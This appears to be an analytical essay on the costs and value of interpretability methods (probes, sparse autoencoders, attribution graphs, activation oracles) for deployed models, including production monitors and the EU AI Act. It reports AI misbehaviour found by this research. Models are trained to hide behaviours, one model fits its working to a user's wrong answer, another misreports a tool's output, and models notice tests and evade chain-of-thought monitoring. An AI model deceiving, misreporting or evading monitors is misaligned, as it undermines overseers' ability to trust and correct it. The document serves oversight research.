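The best-known result comes from *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks* (2025), by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the Google DeepMind team that built Gemma Scope. They compared how well sparse autoencoder features and linear probes detect harmful intent in users' prompts. A linear probe is a weighted sum of the numbers in one layer's activity, with weights fitted to labelled examples, so it needs no dictionary.

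The probes were nearly perfect, even on types of prompt not in their training data. The best single feature couldn't fit the training examples. A combination of about 20 features fit them and also worked on new prompts of the same type, but it did clearly worse than the probe on unfamiliar types. Training the dictionary further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The team also fitted a probe to the dictionary's reconstruction of the activity instead of the activity itself, and it too did worse on unfamiliar prompts. This suggests that the results were worse because the dictionary had discarded information that the task needed. The team decided to give research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

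The compute for a probe also costs very little on the reference model. Running 2,000 labelled prompts of 100 tokens takes about four minutes of H100 time, or 21 cents. Labelling them at a minute each costs $4,000, about as much as the analyst time for three CLT explanations. Once trained, the probe checks every later prompt almost for free.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) found much the same for a broader set of concepts on Gemma 2 2B and 9B. It tested whether each method could detect a concept in text and steer the model to write about it. One of the best detection methods was to subtract the model's average activity on texts without the concept from its average on texts with it. The best steering method was to ask for the concept in the prompt. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either task.

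Part of the steering result came from how the features were chosen. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) later showed that many features respond to a concept but have little effect on the output. When they kept only features with a strong effect, steering improved two- to threefold and came close to methods trained on labelled data. The misleading labels in ADAG's pill example had the same cause.

These results are evidence against training a dictionary to detect or steer known concepts, but they are weaker evidence about circuits. Ameisen and colleagues list poor performance on classification and steering among the known limitations of sparse autoencoders, but their own circuits use transcoders, which were not the main subject of either test. Transcoders probably lose information too, because they also reproduce their targets imperfectly.

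*AuditBench* (Sheshadri and colleagues, 2026) tests something closer to an auditor's work. It contains 56 language models trained to have a hidden behaviour, such as secret loyalties, and not to admit it when asked. An AI agent tried to discover the behaviour with different sets of tools. The most effective tools used a second model to write varied prompts for the model under investigation, which requires no access to its internals. Some tools that worked well by themselves did not help the agent, so a poor result may partly reflect how the agent used the evidence. The tools might rank differently if a skilled analyst used them.

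### Does more computation find better circuits?

*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) scored several low-compute methods on how well they find the components behind a behaviour. It tested them on twelve combinations of model and task, with tasks that included arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. A higher score means that the selected components preserve more of the model's behaviour.

| Method for selecting internal components | Backward passes, relative to input × gradient | Average score |
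|---|---|---|
| Input × gradient | 1 | 0.46 |
| RelP | 1 | 0.72 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 10 | 1.30 |
| Integrated gradients, 30 steps | 30 | 1.29 |
| Expected Gradients | 1 | 1.31 |

RelP is the modified gradient that ADAG uses to build its neuron graphs. Its rules leave the model's output unchanged but make the scores add up properly. Expected Gradients takes gradients at random points between the input and a baseline.

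Ten steps of integrated gradients did far better than a single gradient, and another 20 steps did not improve the result further. Expected Gradients got the same result with a tenth of the passes, so most of the extra computation was unnecessary with the better method.

This matters for the neuron row in the cost table. On addition and subtraction with Llama, RelP scored 0.35 and 0.36, while the ten-step method scored over 1.2 on both. RelP's low scores suggest that a graph built with it may miss important neurons. However, Arora and colleagues put RelP into the two best attribution methods of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark and concluded that it works well for scoring connections between larger modules. The two results don't contradict each other, because the low scores are for individual components.

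A developer could afford to run more passes for each neuron graph. Ten passes instead of one would raise the computation cost per graph from $3 to $30, and the cost per usable explanation from $736 to $844. An increase in the success rate from 25% to 29% would offset the added cost.

None of these scores measures whether a person can understand the selected components. We also can't use them to judge whether a dictionary is worth the resources it requires, because none of the methods in the table uses one.

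### Steps that appear nowhere in the text

Supporters of circuit analysis have a good reply to the negative results. Detecting harmful intent requires only a yes or no answer, which can be checked without knowing the model's intermediate steps. Circuit analysis is meant to show those steps, so it will look inefficient on a task that doesn't require them. A fair test would use a question that can't be answered with methods that take fewer resources.

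The couplet that ends in "rabbit" is probably the best example. The other candidate in its graph, "habit", appears in neither the prompt nor the finished poem, so no attribution method that scores input tokens could have reported it. To test the plan, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for both words and added one for "green" that they had found in a different poem. The change affected the last word of the next line only when made at the line break, where the plan appears in the graph.

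A graph that contradicts the analysts' expectations, as this one did, is worth more than one that confirms them. Researchers could now look for planning in other poems with a linear probe at the line break, which would take very few resources, but they would have had no reason to train that probe before this discovery.

In another, less clear-cut case, a user asks Claude 3.5 Haiku to do a calculation that involves multiplying the cosine of a large number by five, and says they got 4. The model writes that the cosine is about 0.8. The graph in the paper by Lindsey and colleagues shows that the model worked backwards from the user's answer and chose a cosine that would produce 4.

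A saliency map would not show the division, but it would probably put a high score on the user's "4". That would already be suspicious, because a cosine can't depend on what the user hopes to hear. A developer could then change the 4 to a 3 and see whether the cosine became 0.6. Together, the two methods cost a few dollars and would establish the most important fact, that the model made its working fit the answer, while the graph would also show how it did so.

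Even in the Dallas example, a developer who already suspected the answer could check for Texas by running 1,000 short prompts about cities in different states, fitting a probe for the state, and replacing the "Texas" direction with the "California" one. The computation would cost a few cents, and three hours of work would cost $360. However, the probe requires a hypothesis first, whereas the graph revealed Texas without one.

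Whether circuit analysis is worth its higher cost therefore depends on how often a model takes an important step that nobody would think to look for. The published examples show that such steps exist, but not how common they are, because Lindsey and colleagues chose their case studies from the prompts where the method had worked.

Saving the graphs for suspicious outputs doesn't help much either. Suppose a developer makes saliency maps for 1,000 outputs and reads CLT graphs until ten of them have a satisfying explanation. This saves a lot of analyst time, but it raises the dictionary's cost per explanation from $13,500 to $1.35 million. Neuron graphs don't need a dictionary, so they suit selective use much better, if they are good enough.

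A fair comparison would give both approaches the same budget. At 1,000 explanations per model, one CLT explanation costs as much as 125 hours of an analyst's time. In those hours, a second analyst could make saliency maps, train probes and try hundreds of altered prompts. The test would be how accurately each analyst then predicts what the model does on new inputs. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment.

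## Which explanations are produced for deployed models

Developers usually release a large model with a system card, a report on what the model can do and how they tested its safety. These cards are the best public record of the methods developers use to explain their own models, although some analyses may never be published.

### What the system cards report

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) describes several methods for examining the model's internals. Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on one layer, about two thirds of the way up the model. It also fine-tuned a copy of the model as an activation oracle, which receives the activity at one token and writes a 256-token description of it. Anthropic computed attribution graphs for some transcripts.

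The first two methods would be cheap on the reference model. Training a sparse autoencoder with a million features on one layer would take about 1,750 H100-hours for 16 billion tokens, and running the lower two thirds of the model over that text would take another 3,800. Together, these would cost about $17,000 at $3 an hour, or one eight-hundredth of the CLT's price. One oracle description takes a third of a second of computation, so describing every token of a 1,000-token transcript costs about 27 cents.

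Anthropic computed the graphs for a flagship model with weakly causal crosscoders instead of a CLT. In this kind of crosscoder, each feature writes only to its own layer and later ones. The description of the method doesn't give the number of layers or features, so nobody outside the company can tell what the graphs cost. On the reference model, a crosscoder for four layers would cost about $36,000 to train, while one for all 100 layers would cost about as much as the CLT.

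One graph explains why Opus 4.6 sometimes misreported a tool's output. In a test, a tool returned 492 for a maths problem whose correct answer was 491, and the model claimed that the tool had returned 491. Features for bugs and deception were active, so Anthropic investigated whether the model meant to deceive. The graph showed two competing mechanisms. One drew on an "ends in 92" feature at the tool's result. The other, which was stronger and led the model to output 491, drew on an "ends in 91" feature from earlier in the prompt, where the model had already worked out the answer.

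Anthropic concluded that the model had relied on its own earlier calculation and had not set out to deceive. The features alone had pointed to a more alarming explanation, which makes this the best published example of a graph correcting a less resource-intensive method during the testing of a new model. But the graph explains where 491 came from better than why the model credited the tool with it. Deception features became active again after the false report, and the oracle described the answer as deceptive. Anthropic interprets this as the model noticing the discrepancy only afterwards.

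Anthropic explained other odd behaviours without a graph. An early version of the model answered an English message about drinking vodka at 3 a.m. in Russian. Anthropic ran the oracle over every token of this transcript and four others with unexpected language changes, then searched the descriptions for keywords. The model had apparently guessed the user's native language long before it replied. A feature for Russia was active early in the vodka message, which supported this interpretation.

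Anthropic also used the single-layer features for monitoring. It chose features for concepts such as deception, distress and awareness of being tested, and tracked them on a fraction of the transcripts from the later stages of training. One class of test-awareness features had true positives in about one in 1,000 reinforcement learning transcripts. Anthropic used these transcripts to identify the kinds of training task that made the model suspicious.

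Anthropic also tested whether the model's suspicion that it was being tested affected its behaviour. It subtracted the model's activity on one prompt from its activity on a nearly identical one to get a direction for "this is a test". Suppressing one of four such directions moderately increased misbehaviour in automated audits, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from the system prompt. Anthropic left open whether the model behaves better when it thinks someone is testing it, or whether noticing a test is part of how it recognises misuse.

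The oracle's estimate of unspoken test awareness is less convincing. Anthropic sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the model as aware if the oracle's description of any token mentioned a test. If each description had an independent 5% chance of wrongly mentioning a test, this rule would flag 92% of transcripts from a model with no such awareness.

None of this appears to have changed the decision to release the model. Anthropic reports that no misaligned behaviour was serious enough to affect its deployment assessment. The internal methods helped it interpret what it had seen and judge how far to trust its tests.

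Other releases used some of the same methods. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the work on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic again trained a sparse autoencoder on one middle layer and used gradient attribution to find the features that affected the model's behaviour. According to a system card passage quoted in *GPT-6 Astra*, a LessWrong review, OpenAI used probes on GPT-6 Astra to identify refusals, then counted them as successes to get a cautious upper limit on what the model could do.

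| Release | Internal methods reported | What the results informed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Features compared between training checkpoints | Showed a sharp rise in test awareness |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | The same comparison; suppression of test awareness | How far to trust behavioural tests |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Single-layer features, activation oracle, suppression of test awareness, attribution graphs | Interpretation of odd behaviour; trust in tests |
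| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Single-layer features chosen by gradient attribution | Which internal concepts drove behaviour |
| Claude Opus 4.7, April 2026 | Feature monitoring; suppression of test awareness | Showed more deception with test awareness suppressed |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Probes for refusals | Upper limits on capability scores |

The table is a selection that leaves out Anthropic's later cards, up to Claude Opus 5.5, and Google's reports on Gemini, so it can't show whether graphs became more common during 2026. It does show that developers repeatedly used methods that need at most one layer's dictionary.

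### Checks that run on every request

The tests in a system card cover a limited number of transcripts. A method that runs on all of a model's traffic has to use far less compute per transcript, and probes are the main internal method that meets this requirement.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect misuse from a model's internal activity. Google has deployed probes based on this work in public versions of Gemini. The main difficulty was that probes which worked on short inputs did much worse on long ones.

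A basic probe scores each token, and the developer has to combine the scores into one verdict, which is difficult for long inputs. In a hypothetical conversation of 100,000 tokens, 100 of them harmful, averaging would dilute the harmful tokens' scores a thousandfold. Taking the highest score avoids this, but if the probe raised a false alarm on one token in a million, it would flag about 10% of harmless conversations of that length. Kramár and colleagues designed new kinds of probe to handle long inputs.

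The table compares the extra computation that several checks require on a 100-token prompt to the reference model, measured in forward passes over that prompt.

| Check | Extra computation, in forward passes |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on one layer | 1/20,000,000 |
| All features of a million-feature dictionary on one layer | 1/20 |
| A separate monitor model with a tenth of the parameters | 1/10 |
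| Gradient saliency for one output token | 1 to 2 |
| Attribution graph | 800 to 10,000 |

The probes in Gemini are more complex than a linear probe, but their computation is negligible and would remain so unless they were thousands of times larger. Tracking a single feature from a dictionary takes about as much computation as running one linear probe, since both multiply the layer's activations by a single vector.

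Gradient saliency takes little computation for a single explanation, but running it on all traffic would double the computation for processing prompts, or triple it where the serving software had discarded the values that the backward pass needs. Producing attribution graphs for all traffic would be infeasible, even if reading them took no effort.

Developers rarely publish the overhead of production checks. Anthropic reported in 2025 that using separate models to screen requests and answers added 23.7% to the computation needed to run Claude. In early 2026 it described a successor that combined such models with linear probes and needed about one-fortieth as much computation as a single large classifier.

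OpenAI relies more on reading what the model writes. For Astra, it monitors the full record of the model's actions, including the reasoning the model writes before its answer (its chain of thought). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that this monitoring covers all external use in which the model can call tools, "with significant compute cost". OpenAI doesn't give a figure. But if it can spend significant compute on monitoring every such request, it could presumably also produce a few hundred attribution graphs, so it must expect monitoring to be more useful.

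Of the internal methods, probes and monitors run most often in production and explain the least. They alert the developer when a request resembles misuse, but they don't show how the model arrived at its answer.

### What users and regulated firms receive

Users of a commercial model don't see this internal evidence. They can ask the model for its reasons, read a summary of its reasoning where the product shows one, or follow citations to documents. Since January 2025, Anthropic's API has been able to link statements in an answer to passages in documents the customer supplies. Such a citation lets the reader check a statement, but it doesn't prove that the passage caused the model to make it.

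A firm that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can compute token attribution. Customers of a closed model can only approximate it by removing parts of the prompt and resubmitting it. For a 1,000-token prompt with 20 sentences, removing each sentence in turn takes 20 requests. At $5 per million input tokens, that costs about 10 cents, or $1 with ten repetitions to average out random variation. Customers can therefore afford rough attributions, but they can't compute gradients or attribution graphs without the weights.

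Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives some people a right to an explanation, but not to a circuit analysis. It applies when a decision is based on the output of certain high-risk systems, has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and, in that person's view, harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. These systems include those used in hiring, education, credit scoring and law enforcement, but not those used in critical infrastructure. The person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

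The duty falls on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. If a bank rejects a loan after a language model has assessed the application, the bank has to explain the rejection, even if another company built the model and keeps its weights secret. The bank could explain that the model scored the application, that an employee confirmed the result, and that missed payments were the main reason. A saliency map might help the bank check whether missed payments were the main reason. The article does not require an account of the model's internal steps.

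It is less clear when the right starts to apply, though on the face of the Act it already does. In Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which shows the Act with the July 2026 amendments, the general starting date is still 2 August 2026, and Article 86 is not among the postponed provisions. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's bulletin, also gives that date as the start for everything not already in force or postponed.

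However, the article covers only high-risk systems, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) lists the rules for classifying such systems among the postponed provisions. For the uses covered by Article 86, those rules apply from 2 December 2027. A deployer could argue that no system is legally high-risk until then. An applicant could answer that an annex to the Act already lists the relevant uses, and that lawmakers would have postponed Article 86 if they had wanted to delay it. Regulators or courts will have to settle this, but several member states had not yet appointed all the authorities they need.

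Article 86 also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. EU data protection law gives people a right to information about the logic of some automated decisions. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice interpreted that right in a case about an Austrian credit score that had led a mobile phone company to refuse an applicant a contract. The court required an intelligible account of how the applicant's data had been used, and held that neither the algorithm nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. By that standard, an attribution graph with hundreds of nodes would be a poor explanation for the applicant, however faithful it was to the model.

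### Where cost may have shaped the evidence

Most of what researchers know about circuits in production models comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Lindsey and colleagues call Anthropic's "lightweight production model". Their introduction doesn't say why they chose it. One plausible reason is that a smaller model needs a smaller dictionary and lets researchers repeat experiments faster. Ameisen and colleagues mention the dictionary's up-front expense but don't connect it with the choice of model. The graphs for Opus 4.6, published less than a year later, show that the method can also be used on larger models.

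Gemma Scope 2 has CLTs only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* warns that the computation needed for circuit work "can grow very large especially for bigger base models", and suggests that users choose dictionaries with 16,000 features per layer over those with 262,000. This warning is about the computation users will need, and the post doesn't explain why the larger models have no CLT.

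The formula from the section on training can help test whether price accounts for which explanations are produced for deployed models. Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers and a width of 5,376.

| Hypothetical CLT for Gemma 3 27B | Narrow | Wide |
|---|---|---|
| Features per layer | 16,000 | 262,000 |
| Training tokens | 1 billion | 10 billion |
| Parameters | 0.17 trillion | 2.8 trillion |
| H100-hours | 580 | 93,000 |
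| Price at $3 an hour | $1,700 | $280,000 |

The price of the narrow CLT could not have deterred Google, even if training took seven times as long as the formula predicts. But it might not have been worth releasing, because it would have only half as many features as Ameisen and colleagues assumed for a model with 2 billion parameters. The wide CLT would have nearly three times as many parameters as are reported for the whole Gemma Scope 2 release, and its weights would fill 5.6 TB. Few outside researchers could use a dictionary of that size. The practical difficulty of building and using a good CLT therefore explains the lack of CLTs for the larger models better than the rental price of the chips does.

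Published graphs also tend to cover short prompts, and here the link with effort is stronger, because longer prompts take more computation and more reading time. The graphs usually explain one output token at a time. Limits on the analyst's time explain this better than limits on computation, because each new token may involve different features, while extending a full graph to another token takes little extra computation.

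The case studies are also mostly successes. Lindsey and colleagues call theirs "undoubtedly a biased sample" and describe them as proof that certain mechanisms exist. Researchers in every field prefer to publish results that worked, so this bias would exist even if graphs took no effort. The effort probably makes it worse, because when only one prompt in four gives a satisfying result, writing up the other three means spending more hours on graphs that have already taken several.

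Release schedules, as well as cost, limit which explanations can be produced. The CLT for the reference model would take 11 days to train on about 16,700 H100s, a long time to fit between a model's final version and its release. Anthropic trained its sparse autoencoder for Opus 4.6 on a version from partway through the later training, then checked that it still worked on other versions. It also kept using an oracle made from an early version. Both choices save time as well as money.

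The Opus 4.6 card explicitly mentions resources in describing a different test, in which Anthropic retrained the model on paraphrased reasoning to check for hidden messages. Anthropic ran this test on an unfinished version of the model because it was so resource-intensive. External testers were short of time, a problem that graphs requiring fewer resources would not have done much to solve. Apollo Research received its first version of the model on 24 January and saw that the model often remarked on being tested. It expected that better experiments would take too long to develop, and gave no formal assessment.

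### Is cost the reason circuits are rare?

Attribution graphs clearly cost too much to produce for everyday traffic. Whether cost also explains why developers publish so few of them for selected cases is less clear. The reference model would cost about $48 million to train on 15 trillion tokens at the same chip price, so a developer that had paid for the model could probably afford $13.5 million for its CLT. But it would have to believe that the graphs were worth the money, chips and staff that it could otherwise use to train the next model.

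The recurring methods that Anthropic lists for Opus 4.6 don't include scores for input tokens, even though gradient saliency takes little compute. Anthropic may have used saliency without mentioning it. Still, someone auditing a model usually wants to know about its intentions, suspicions or plans, which may not match any word in the prompt. If the question is about a particular word, the auditor can remove it and run the model again, which gives more direct evidence than a gradient.

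The work on Mythos Preview uses gradients to score internal features instead of words. The backward pass takes little compute, and scoring features gives an answer in terms of concepts such as "security bypass". So developers are willing to use gradient attribution when it answers a question they have.

Some researchers think circuit analyses are rare because they help too little. Google DeepMind's interpretability team made this case in December 2025, when it announced a move from reverse-engineering models to what it called pragmatic interpretability. The team would start from a problem that matters for safety, try simple methods first, and measure progress on tasks with a checkable result. Its argument was mainly about results. The team was disappointed by how little the more ambitious work had achieved, both its own and other people's, and thought existing techniques struggled with large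 models, long reasoning and agents. It had already found that simple probes did better than sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful requests.

The argument has some force, because the methods that developers use most are simple and work on problems they already have. But tasks with a checkable result favour methods that detect something known in advance. In the case of the misreported tool result, the graph suggested that Anthropic's initial suspicion was wrong. A project judged only by how well it detected deception might have counted the active deception features as a success.

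Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic have defended circuit work on different grounds. They compare their tools to a microscope, whose worth depends on the discoveries it makes possible, and argue that a young science needs careful description before it has settled theories. They also expect the failures of current methods to show where to look next. On this view, an explanation of one rhyme can be worth far more than the work it took if it leads to a test for planning that is easy to run on other models. But this argument can justify almost any spending, since nobody can set a date by which the discoveries should have arrived.

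OpenAI's results on Astra give a more practical reason to continue. Astra controls what it writes in its chain of thought better than its predecessor did, and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading the chain of thought. Methods that read internal activity become more useful as written reasoning becomes less reliable, but this applies to probes and oracles as much as to circuits.

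Oracles may be the strongest competitors. Anthropic tried its Opus 4.6 oracle on the couplet about a carrot, at the line break where the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku had shown a plan to end with "rabbit". The oracle predicted a rabbit without being trained to look for rhymes. But its description also repeated the first line almost word for word, so it could have guessed the rhyme from the text instead of reading a plan. The work on Haiku is better evidence because the researchers changed the planned word and observed a different ending. Still, an oracle takes little enough compute that an analyst could run it first, then test its suggestion with a similar intervention.

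Poor coverage of attention explains developers' limited use of attribution graphs less well now than it did in 2025. The original graphs left out why a model attended to one part of a prompt and not another, which is often what matters in a long conversation. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic drew on its newer work on attention, and the graph of the tool result depends on which earlier answer the model attended to. This one example shows that developers can now apply graphs to some questions about attention, though it doesn't show that the problem is solved.

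Outsiders don't produce circuits for Claude or Astra because they lack access, but they also produce few for the largest open models, whose weights anyone can download. The public dictionaries described earlier cover models of up to about 30 billion parameters, while the largest open models have up to 2.4 trillion. In 16-bit format, the weights of a model with 2.4 trillion parameters fill 60 H100s, which together cost $180 an hour to rent. A company can afford that for a few weeks of research, but many university groups can't.

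Neuron graphs do not need a dictionary, so they can help show whether the cost of training one is the main obstacle to explaining very large models. If it is, researchers should soon publish neuron graphs for very large open models. Arora and colleagues demonstrated the method on a model with 8 billion parameters, and nobody seems to have published a comparable study of a model with hundreds of billions. The method was new in 2026, so researchers may simply not have had enough time. If the gap lasts, it will suggest that other obstacles, such as hosting the models, the analysts' hours or doubts about the results, matter more than the cost of training dictionaries.
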